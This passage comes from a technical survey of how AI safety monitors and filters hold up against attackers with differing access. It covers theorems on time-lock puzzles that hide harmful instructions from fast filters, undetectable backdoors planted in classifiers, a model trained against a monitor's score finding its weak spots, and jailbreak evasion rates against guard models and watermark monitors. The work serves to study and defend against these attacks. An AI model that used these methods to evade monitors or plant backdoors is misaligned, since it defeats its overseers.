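| The monitored model | Whatever its training data and context contain about the monitor | Its outputs | None from a silent monitor, a score per output if the monitor is used in training | Limited by the number of outputs | During training and after release |

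Most evaluations treat the user as the attacker. The user's access profile changes completely if the operator uses a guard model whose weights anyone can download, because the user can then test attacks on an exact copy of the guard.

A supplier might be a company that trains a model for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived fine-tuning and additional safety training. Villa and colleagues' game covers this attacker only in part, because inject_learn lets the attacker replace training data but not edit the finished parameters. A supplier with complete access to the model may have no knowledge of, or access to, the monitor that a customer later adds.

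In the same game, the attacker always chooses the prompt. A third party who plants text in a web page and waits for somebody else's assistant to read it can't do that. This makes them weaker than the attacker in the game, so a proven bound would cover them, but an attack that needs a special prompt may be useless to them. However, they can also buy a subscription and test the page on their own account. Evaluators who consider each role separately will miss such combinations.

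The monitored model can itself be the attacker, without outside help. If developers train it on the monitor's score, training can find the monitor's weak spots, just as it can find a judge's, even if the model has no plan to evade the monitor. A run that scores 64 outputs at each of 50,000 steps makes 3.2 million queries with numerical feedback, which few customers could match. After release, the same model may get no feedback. Testing the deployed model with a monitor that returns no feedback therefore doesn't show how robust the monitor would be if someone later trained against it.

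### Where the analogy with cryptography fails

Most monitors have no secret key, so an attacker who knows everything about an ordinary classifier has nothing left to guess. Testers can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle to such a monitor by assuming that its weights will leak, but the monitor may well fail the test.

The referee is a bigger difficulty. A cryptographic challenger only has to check whether the attacker's guess equals b. No program can check in the same way whether a response is harmful, and people disagree about cases such as a detailed history of a nerve-agent attack. Researchers have to replace φ with human graders or another language model, both of which make mistakes. If a grader wrongly calls 2% of harmless answers harmful, an attacker who produces 1,000 harmless, unflagged answers will appear to have won about 20 times. Attackers who optimise against an automated grader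 can also end up producing harmless answers that it marks as harmful. The grader is then itself a judge under attack and needs its own access profile.

The error rates of cryptographic schemes and AI monitors differ by many orders of magnitude. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that in games nobody can win by guessing, the attacker's success rate itself must be negligible. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests fails this standard even without an attacker. Cryptographers can lengthen a key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. The closest equivalent for a monitor is its threshold, but lowering it causes more false alarms. Testing also can't establish that a monitor meets the cryptographic standard. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases of a certain kind,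 an evaluator needs about 30,000 such cases without a miss, and that rate would still be far above 2⁻⁶⁴.

Numbers as small as that come from proofs, which monitors generally lack. Vassilev and colleagues contrast AI with cryptography, writing that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power the attacker has. The contrast is slightly overstated, because public-key schemes such as ElGamal don't have such proofs either and rely on unproven assumptions about hard problems. But many mathematicians have attacked those problems for decades, and one assumption can support thousands of systems. A particular classifier, by contrast, may have been tested by only a few people for some weeks, and their failure to evade it is weak evidence about the next version or about an attacker with a different profile.

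## What has been proved about levels of access

Theorists can prove very little about trained classifiers, but for some simpler systems they have proved how much harder defence becomes when the attacker can see more. The clearest results concern data-stream algorithms, which summarise a long sequence of items without storing it. An internet provider might use one to estimate how many different addresses sent traffic today. Like a monitor, such an algorithm processes inputs that someone else chooses, and it can fail if that person adapts the inputs to its answers.

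### Three attackers on a data stream

In the security game for a stream, an algorithm estimates a quantity, such as the number of different items so far. In each round the attacker adds an item and the algorithm updates its estimate. The attacker wins if any estimate is wrong by more than an agreed margin, say 10%. The algorithm may use random numbers but has far too little memory to store the whole stream.

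- An oblivious attacker chooses the stream in advance, or at least independently of the algorithm's random numbers.
- A black-box adaptive attacker sees each estimate before choosing the next item. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, gave the version of this game that later papers use.
- A white-box attacker also sees the algorithm's entire memory and every random number it has used so far, but not the ones it has yet to draw. Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, introduced this attacker.

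For a monitor, these correspond roughly to input-only access, query access, and the ability to read weights and activations while the system runs.

An algorithm that uses no random numbers is equally safe from all three, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can already predict everything it will do. But for many quantities, such algorithms need an impractical amount of memory. Using random numbers reduces the memory needed, but this reduction may depend on the attacker not knowing those numbers.

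### A sketch with hidden signs

One example is an algorithm by Alon, Matias and Szegedy that estimates the sum of the squares of the item counts in a stream, which is large when a few items dominate. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) use it as the first example in their survey, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*. The algorithm randomly assigns each possible item a plus or minus sign and keeps a single running total of the counts, each multiplied by its item's sign. It then squares that total to get the estimate.

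If four possible items have the signs (+, −, +, −) and each appears once, the counts are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the true sum of squares is 4. The signed total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is 0. An attacker who can see the signs can therefore make the estimate useless with four items. If the stream also allows deletions, the attacker can produce the counts (1, −1, 1, −1). The true sum of squares is still 4, but the signed total is now 4, so the estimate is 16.

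Hidden signs prevent this if the attacker has to fix the input in advance. There are 16 equally likely sign patterns. For the counts (1, 1, 1, 1), six of them give a total of 0, eight give 2 or −2, and two give 4 or −4. The average estimate is

(6 × 0 + 8 × 4 + 2 × 16) / 16 = 4,

which is exactly right. The same happens with any fixed counts x₁, x₂, and so on. Squaring the total produces the squares xᵢ², which we want, and cross terms such as 2s₁s₂x₁x₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the signs. Each cross term is as likely to be positive as negative, so on average they cancel. A single total is still unreliable (it gives 0 in six cases out of 16), so practical versions average many totals with separate signs. The number of totals grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted relative error.

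This calculation assumes that the signs are independent of the input, but an attacker who sees the estimates can break that independence. If the estimate for the counts (1, 1, 1, 1) is 0, the attacker learns that two signs are plus and two are minus, which leaves only six of the 16 patterns. Further estimates can rule out more patterns. Woodruff and Zhou describe an attacker who sees only the estimates, never the signs, and ends up with a stream of n possible items whose true sum of squares is at most n while the estimate is around n^1.5. With n = 10,000, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

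This can happen without anyone intending it. Woodruff and Zhou point out that an optimisation procedure or a recommendation system can have the same effect because its next inputs depend on earlier outputs. Training a model on a monitor's score creates the same kind of feedback.

### What adaptive access costs

To show that adaptive attackers are harder to resist in general, someone has to find a task on which every algorithm does worse against them, since a better algorithm might succeed where one sketch fails, using no more memory. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, were the first to do this. For every number w, they constructed a streaming problem that an algorithm can solve using memory proportional to log² w against an oblivious attacker, but that requires memory of at least w against an adaptive one. If w is a million,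 log² w is about 400 with logarithms to base 2. The theorem requires the estimates to stay within a small constant error, and it makes no assumption about anyone's computing power. The streams are long, on the order of w⁵ items.

Their proof starts from a statistics problem in which an analyst asks what share of a population has various properties, and a mechanism answers from a random sample of n people. If the analyst chooses all the questions in advance, the sample averages are accurate for a number of questions exponential in n. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the analyst can use those answers to find questions for which the sample is unrepresentative, and no computationally efficient mechanism can answer more than about n² questions accurately. Kaplan and colleagues turned this problem into a stream whose first n items are the sample and whose later items specify the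 questions. They showed that an algorithm with little memory retains so little of the sample that accurate answers about the sample would also have to be accurate about the population. A robust algorithm with little memory would therefore answer more questions accurately than is possible. The n² limit relies on encryption that is secure only against computationally efficient mechanisms, so they replaced it with encryption that is secure against anyone with limited storage, which includes the streaming algorithm.

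The problem they used is artificial, and on many standard tasks, resisting an adaptive attacker takes much less extra memory. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues had already found robust algorithms for several of these tasks that need only slightly more memory than ordinary ones. The memory gap between robust and ordinary algorithms looked much larger for streams with deletions. In *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025) still described it as exponential for a family of standard statistics in November 2025, and they studied attackers with little memory as a possible way around it. Then, in *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the exponential gap for several of these statistics, including the number of distinct items, against attackers with unlimited memory. In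 November 2026, the same group proved, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that estimating the sum of squares needs almost no more memory against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one.

That November paper, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, also gives an example of a query budget that can be calculated from a theorem. Earlier work had proved that an attacker can break any fixed sketch that stores r signed or otherwise weighted totals with roughly r + ε²r² adaptive queries. The smallest useful sketch has about 1/ε² totals, so it lasts for at most about 1/ε² queries, or around a hundred when the error ε is 10% (ignoring logarithmic factors). The paper gives a sketch that survives about that many. To handle much longer streams, its full algorithm uses many sketches and consults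 each one only about 1/ε² times. A monitor with a secret key might similarly need a new key after a certain number of visible verdicts, though the theorem doesn't give that number for a neural network.

The paper has a matching result for the statistician's problem. About √k/α + 1/α² samples are enough to answer k adaptive questions with an error of at most α, which is close to the known minimum. For 10,000 questions and an error of one percentage point, that is 20,000 samples, compared with a million for the best earlier general method and 100 million for a fresh set of samples for each question, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Anyone who repeatedly adjusts a monitor to its score on one set of test cases is also asking adaptive questions, but they get the guarantee only if the scores come from a suitable randomised mechanism instead of raw averages.

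*Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense--Sparse Trade-offs* (2021) defines a version of the game in which the attacker may request at most q estimates and learns nothing in the other rounds. This limit, q, is a query budget in the sense that an access profile requires.

### When the attacker can read everything

Against a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power, neither hidden signs nor any other method can save much memory. Ajtai and colleagues proved that, for some constant factor, any algorithm that estimates the sum of squares to within that factor with probability at least 2/3 against such an attacker needs memory proportional to n, the number of possible items, even if the stream has no deletions. Against an oblivious attacker, memory proportional to log n is enough.

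The proof uses a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a file of n bits, and Alice must send one message that lets Bob decide whether the files are identical. With random numbers, she can send a fingerprint of about log n bits, which is very unlikely to match the fingerprint of Bob's file if the files differ. Without randomness, she has to send about n bits. Ajtai and colleagues showed that any algorithm that resists white-box attackers gives Alice a way to write her message without randomness, using no more bits than the algorithm's memory. The memory therefore has to be about n bits.

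More is possible if the attacker's computing power is limited. A collision-resistant hash function turns long inputs into short outputs, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output, even though everyone knows the function. Using such tools, Ajtai and colleagues built algorithms that withstand white-box attackers on tasks where no deterministic algorithm does as well. One estimates the number of distinct items in a stream with deletions, using much less memory than n, provided the attacker can't solve a certain lattice problem. (Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and finding short vectors in them seems to be hard even for quantum computers.) The estimate is crude, and at one setting it may be wrong by a factor of √n, which is 1,000 for a million possible items.

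Even so, this algorithm has no secret key, and a monitor whose weights have leaked has no secret left either. The result shows that lacking a secret doesn't by itself make security impossible. But the security has to come from a task that is too hard for the attacker to compute, and nobody designs ordinary classifiers around such a task.

### A filter that is much faster than its model

The best-known impossibility theorem about monitors depends on the defender's computing power. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters, which are monitors that accept or reject a prompt before the model reads it, or an answer before the user sees it. Their main theorem is that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

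The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The person who sets the puzzle multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a starting number r, and asks for the result of squaring it t times in a row, modulo n. The setter can use the primes to compute the answer quickly. Without them, the only known way is to do all t squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

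With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If r is 2 and t is 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter knows the primes and can therefore reduce the exponent modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ = 16. In this toy example the solver soon notices that the numbers repeat, but that doesn't happen with primes hundreds of digits long, and t can be in the billions.

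The proof has four steps.

1. A program that writes innocent prompts chooses its words with the help of random bits. Ball and colleagues show how to arrange this so that anyone who knows the program can recover the bits from the finished text.
2. The attacker replaces the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look like random bits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text looks like any other innocent prompt.
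3. The model recovers the bits, spends t steps on the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. A filter that could recognise these prompts in much less than t steps could also distinguish an unsolved puzzle from random bits in that time, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

Input-only access to the filter is enough for the attacker here. They never see a verdict, have no copy of the filter and need only one attempt. So two common ways to protect a monitor, keeping the filter secret and limiting queries, would make no difference.

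But the attacker needs an unusual model. Ball and colleagues start with an ordinary model that has some harmful behaviour and construct a second one that also looks for puzzles and solves them. They admit that this second model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't help an attacker who can only send prompts to an ordinary model. The innocent prompts must also vary enough to contain a hidden message. For example, a service that accepts only 16 fixed commands leaves room for four bits, and its filter can reject everything else.

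"Much faster" is also a strong condition. In the formal theorem, the filter's running time has to grow more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take well under a million. A monitor that always uses 1% of the model's computation would take ten billion steps, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The guarantee of disguise is also weaker than is usual in cryptography. The filter's advantage shrinks only like some power of 1/λ, where λ measures the size of the puzzle, so it isn't negligible.

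Ball and colleagues prove three variants, which cover more powerful filters but assume more about the model. One-way functions, which appear in the table, are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter checks | What the model does for the attacker | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Solves hidden puzzles | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
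| Prompts | Shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient filters | One-way functions |
| Prompts | Publishes a key, which the filter also sees, and keeps the matching secret key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption |
| Answers | Hides harmful content in normal-looking answers | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. That goes further than the main theorem, because a filter that can run for t steps could recover the bits and solve the puzzle itself. They reply that a developer able to run such a filter might as well train it to replace the untrusted model, and would have to worry about whether the filter was aligned. However, they treat computing time as if it were intelligence.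 Repeated squaring takes a long time, but a very simple program can do it, and that program couldn't replace a chatbot.

The main theorem establishes that a robustness claim has to include the defender's computing power. A monitor that is robust when paired with a small model may fail with a larger one that can decode what the monitor can't. So if a developer upgrades the model but not the monitor, the old claim no longer applies, even though the attacker's access is the same. The claim should also specify whether the monitor reads only text. A monitor that reads the model's activations could search for the harmful instruction after the model has decoded it, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also defines the filters it studies as having limited computing power.

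### Does the model have to be trustworthy?

Villa and colleagues object to the theorem that filters on answers can fail, which seems to conflict with a more hopeful result in their own framework. In that result, one system proposes answers and a second accepts or rejects them. If each system is complete and secure for its own criterion, such as helpfulness for the first and harmlessness for the second, the combination is complete and secure for both.

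Villa and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at how Ball and colleagues construct the malicious model. The model hides a message in its answers that the filter can't detect, and the standard of harm is specially designed to decode the message and classify the answer as harmful. Villa and colleagues argue that such a model contradicts completeness, because it gives unacceptable answers even when nobody attacks it.

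That is correct, and it shows that the two results are compatible. But it doesn't much help a developer who wants a filter because they don't trust the model. To use the hopeful result, they would first have to know that the model is complete, which no benchmark can establish.

The objection is even weaker against the theorem about prompts. The model in that theorem answers ordinary prompts as the original model does in all but a small fraction of cases, so it would probably pass any test made up of ordinary prompts. Strictly, it isn't complete either, because completeness covers prompts from any efficient program that hasn't seen the model, including the program that writes the disguised prompts. But by that standard the original model isn't complete, because it already responds harmfully to some prompts that an efficient program could send. If completeness excludes every model that anyone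 can prompt into responding harmfully, a prompt filter would be of little use for the models that remain.

The theorem about answers has a different weakness. Its puzzles take time exponential in the model's own running time, so no feasible program can recognise the harm, and a person who received the answer couldn't decode it without the shortcut. Ball and colleagues treat harm as a matter of what an answer does in the world, not as the output of a program that anyone runs. Some real harms may be like that, such as a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. But the theorem has little bearing on answers that have to be readable to do damage, such as a nerve-agent recipe. Villa and colleagues do agree with Ball and colleagues about the complexity of defence. They expect the system that checks answers to be about as complex as the one that proposes them, and they cite Ball and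 colleagues' paper as a reason why this may be unavoidable.

### Backdoors that an auditor can't find

If a developer buys a monitor from someone else, it also matters whether an audit would reveal a backdoor in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits in an application so that the bank approves it. A monitor is also a classifier, so its supplier could similarly plant a backdoor that lets slightly altered harmful messages through.

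The attacker in this setting controls the training, and the auditor's access varies. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that they use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what the auditor can see, which is the opposite of normal usage. A black-box auditor may submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box auditor gets the full description of the classifier, including its weights. The paper's definition of undetectability works like the encryption game, with the auditor in the codebreaker's role, trying to guess whether a classifier is honest or has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor does noticeably better than chance, so the security of the scheme protects whoever planted the backdoor.

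The black-box construction works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier, and when part of an input is a valid signature on the rest, the checker changes the output. An auditor could test a billion inputs without triggering it, because finding a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. Even someone who has seen other people's triggered inputs can't make a new one. But the construction doesn't hide the checker, so an auditor who reads the weights might notice it.

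The white-box construction hides the backdoor from that auditor too, but only in much simpler models. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The trainer draws those numbers from a distribution that looks like the proper one but contains a secret pattern. An auditor with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the difference unless they can solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer. This backdoor is easier to steal, because it is triggered by adding the key to the input. Anyone who sees an input before and after can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves.

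The white-box result also suggests that an auditor could benefit from access to the training as well as the finished model. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who demanded proof that the training was done correctly could still receive a backdoored model. A customer who supplied the random numbers, or could verify where they came from, could rule out this backdoor without having to detect it. Averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

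Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based white-box construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the backdoor does, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They also describe a 2024 extension of the white-box result to some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to be practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

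Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and hides the backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, apart from a small statistical difference. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, this difference is proportional to √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is about 1% for a million inputs and 100 numbers. The owner of the backdoor can change any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. The construction requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition has precedents in practice, but a typical language model doesn't satisfy all of them.

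How the attacker plants the backdoor matters too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and training installs the backdoor only if the model learns that rule from the labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

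Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it depended on a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. These results don't contradict those of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker can alter the classifier itself or its random numbers. They also concern reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggering inputs, which an auditor checking a model before release usually won't have.

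### From theorems to a particular monitor

Each of these theorems covers a whole class of systems, which makes them useful for refuting general claims. If a company says that its query-based audit would find any backdoor in any classifier, the signature construction proves it wrong, assuming one-way functions exist. The puzzle theorem likewise refutes a claim that a very fast prompt filter can protect every possible model. No experiment could settle either question, because there would always be another audit or filter to try.

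These results don't show that a particular classifier has a backdoor, or that a particular model solves hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues defend the relevance of their contrived model by citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take contrived constructions seriously, but it is one case, picked because the weakness turned out to matter, and it doesn't indicate how many theoretical weaknesses never mattered.

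The positive theorems are no easier to apply to trained monitors. We can calculate how long a sketch will withstand attack because we know the formula for its estimate, the distribution of its signs and the true answer. For a trained monitor, we have only the learned weights, so we have to measure its evasion rate for each access profile.

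## Experiments that test one monitor against several attackers

Evasion rates for different access profiles are easiest to interpret when only the access changes. The experimenter keeps the monitor, its threshold and the definition of harm the same, varies the attacker's access, and compares the results. If the evasion rate rises from 10% to 60% with more access, the extra access must be the cause, unless the difference is due to chance. Whoever runs the monitor then knows what to keep away from attackers, and how much the evasion rate could rise if attackers get it.

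*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a very small experiment of this kind on a detector for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The detector caught 19 of 20 attempts by attackers who didn't know its rule, and 0 of 20 by attackers who did. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be as low as 75% against uninformed attackers and as high as 17% against informed ones (at 95% confidence), but that is still a large difference. The paper acknowledges that the rule is public, so any real attacker has it.

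An experimenter can vary the query budget in the same way. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest attacker and the most robust target were both Gemini 4 Argon, a language model from Google. With this pairing, the target resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget. The target was not a monitor, but the same comparison would work equally well for one.

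Benchmarks often compare many monitors against one attacker instead. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests seven detectors against an attacker that draws attempts from a fixed distribution and gets no feedback. This is a fair way to choose a detector for a service whose attackers behave like that, but it can't show whether the best detector would still be the best against an attacker who practises on a copy of it.

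The idea of varying only the access comes from research on spam and malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers that look for malware in PDF files. One attacker had the trained classifier. Another knew the classifier's type and which features it used, but had to train a surrogate on files from elsewhere. The experimenters also varied how much of a file each attacker could change, which gives a curve for each attacker instead of a single rate. They concluded that such classifiers are easy to evade.

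Very few real attackers have the trained classifier, but *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, argues that this case is still worth testing because the result is an upper bound on the damage weaker attackers can do. This holds for the study's linear classifiers, because an experimenter can calculate the most effective changes to a file. With a neural network, nobody can be sure of having found the best attack, so the result can't be treated as an upper bound.

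### How activation watermarking works

Aremu and colleagues compared several attackers on a monitor that, unlike most, has a secret key. Watermarking usually means hiding a statistical signal in a text so that only someone with the key can detect it. Their method, activation watermarking, instead trains the model to produce the signal in its activations whenever it writes something harmful. Users who see only the text cannot observe the signal directly.

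The provider sets up the monitor in four steps.

1. Key generation. The provider picks a secret random seed and uses it to draw a random direction, w, in the space of the model's activations at a chosen layer. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that has 3,584 numbers in each activation, so w is a list of 3,584 random numbers.
2. Fine-tuning. The provider trains the model on harmful and harmless responses, so that its activations point towards w during harmful content and away from w otherwise.
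3. Similarity test. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, the provider measures how closely the activation points along w, then averages over the response.
4. Calibration. The provider runs the test on harmless responses and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

The measure in the third step is the cosine similarity:

c = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

Here h is the activation, h · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |h| and |w| are the lengths of h and w drawn as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) gives (1.8 + 3.2) / (5 × 1) = 1, and (4, −3) gives (2.4 − 2.4) / (5 × 1) = 0.

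Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the following quantity small, summed over tokens:

- in harmful responses, D − λrc
- in harmless responses, D + λrc

The first term, D, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from those of the original model. This term limits the damage fine-tuning does to the model's other abilities. The number λ sets the strength of the watermark, and r rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the response. Aremu and colleagues leave out everything before the harmful content because the monitor might otherwise learn to flag ordinary opening sentences.

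An ordinary probe, a small classifier that reads activations, also uses a direction associated with harm. That direction depends on the model and the training data, so someone else who trains a probe on the same model will probably find a similar one. A watermark's direction, however, is arbitrary, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√3,584, or ±0.017. An attacker who builds a copy of the monitor with their own key will therefore almost certainly get a direction nearly perpendicular to the provider's. This is an attempt to meet Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows an attacker to know the whole method as long as the key stays secret.

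### What the attacker could do

The attacker in the experiment has the profile described earlier. It can make unlimited queries to the model but none to the model's monitor, and it knows everything except the key.

The fine-tuned model has to stay secret as well as the key. Its weights contain traces of w, because training pushed the activations towards w. Unlike a thief of encryption software, someone who steals the model may therefore be able to work out the key. Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the deployed model's activations or gradients. A provider who suspects a leak can switch to a new key by fine-tuning the model again, which takes about four hours on a single graphics card for a model of this size.

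The threat model also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, but the adaptive attack in the experiment took about 14 hours on the same card. The measured rates therefore apply to an attacker with modest computing power. Aremu and colleagues say they have no proof that a better attack doesn't exist.

### Evasion with and without adaptation

For comparison, Aremu and colleagues tested two downloadable guard models (Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) and an ordinary probe. All four monitors had a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The table gives the evasion rates for one automatically generated family of jailbreaks, counting only those that produced a harmful response. "Adapted" means the attacker also used feedback from a surrogate of the monitor.

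| Monitor | Evasion, not adapted | Evasion, adapted | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Keyed monitor | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The probe shows why a ranking needs an access profile. It does better than both guard models against attempts that ignore the monitor, but worse than either against adapted attempts. A benchmark with a fixed set of jailbreaks would have ranked the probe above the guards, and a provider who chose it on that basis would have been worse off once attackers began adapting to the monitor.

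The keyed monitor has the lowest evasion rate in both columns, but the 0.37 in the adapted column understates how often an informed attacker could evade it. Tuning attempts to the wrong key evidently made them worse, so an attacker who had read the results would send the unadapted attempts, which succeed 68% of the time. A fair figure for the informed attacker is therefore at least 0.68. This is still 20 percentage points lower than the rate for the better of the two guards, but the adapted column alone would suggest a gap of 42 points.

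The guard models also appear safer under adaptive attacks, which can't be true of the best possible attacks. This may be because the attacker practised on a surrogate, Qwen3Guard-4B, instead of an exact copy of either guard. The surrogate is a smaller relative of Qwen3Guard and comes from a different company than LlamaGuard. A real attacker could download the exact guard, so 0.85 and 0.79 probably underestimate what adaptation can do, and the keyed monitor's true lead over the guards may be larger than in the experiment.

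Without adaptation, the key didn't always help. On ordinary harmful conversations from the public BeaverTails dataset, the keyed monitor's evasion rate was 0.33, worse than Qwen3Guard's 0.20. The keyed monitor had the lowest evasion rate on three of the four jailbreak families, but the probe beat it on the fourth (0.33 compared with 0.46). So a provider whose users rarely try to get past the monitor could reasonably prefer Qwen3Guard.

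Even at 0.37, more than a third of harmful responses go unnoticed. Such a monitor can still be useful if an attacker needs several harmful answers and the provider reviews whole accounts. If each answer independently escaped detection with a probability of 0.68, all five of five answers would escape 15% of the time, compared with 70% at the probe's 0.93. The real chance is probably higher, because one person's attempts are rarely independent.

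Aremu and colleagues also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On one jailbreak family, the keyed monitor had an AUC of 0.92 but missed 67% of the harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUC can be high even when the monitor misses this many because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms for real use.

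All these rates depend on an automated judge, a GPT model that classified responses as harmful or not. Another monitor from the Qwen3Guard family marked where the harmful content began in the training data. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that the keyed monitor may therefore miss the same harmful content as that monitor. The judge could also miss some of these cases.

### When the attacker practises on another key

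Aremu and colleagues tested how much protection comes from the key itself by preparing jailbreaks against detectors with known keys. They kept the jailbreaks that produced a harmful response and evaded the detector, then tried them on detectors with other keys. The evasion rate was 1.00 when the keys matched and between 0.24 and 0.59 when they didn't.

The rate is 1.00 because the experimenters kept only the jailbreaks that the detector missed. This result confirms that a leaked key would let an attacker screen their attempts in private, but it doesn't measure how many attempts they would have to discard.

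The rates for mismatched keys are more informative because they show that an attacker can benefit from practising on a surrogate with a different key. In a secure encryption scheme, such practice would give no noticeable advantage. Here, some harmful responses produce a weak signal whatever the key is, so an attacker can find them on the surrogate. The key can't help when the monitor fails to recognise harmful content.

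Each key's test used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A false-positive rate of 1% on the harmless prompts is two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%. Some of the differences between keys could therefore come from some thresholds being stricter than others.

Another test also used a small sample, of only four keys. A provider deploys one key and needs to know how bad an unlucky choice could be, but four keys are too few to show this. If one key in ten were unusually easy to evade, a random sample of four would include no weak keys 66% of the time. Providers could reduce the risk of deploying a weak key by testing each new one first, and since each key takes about four hours of fine-tuning, discarding some would be practical.

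Aremu and colleagues also tried a surrogate less like the target. They prepared jailbreaks on Mistral-7B, a model from another company, and sent them unchanged to the watermarked Qwen model. The success rates were 0.2% and 0.5% for two families and 4.6% and 13.2% for the others. These rates are far lower than those for mismatched keys, so knowing the base model seems to help the attacker a lot. But jailbreaks prepared on one model often fail to get a harmful answer from another. If the rates count those failures, the Qwen model itself, rather than its monitor, stopped some of the attacks.

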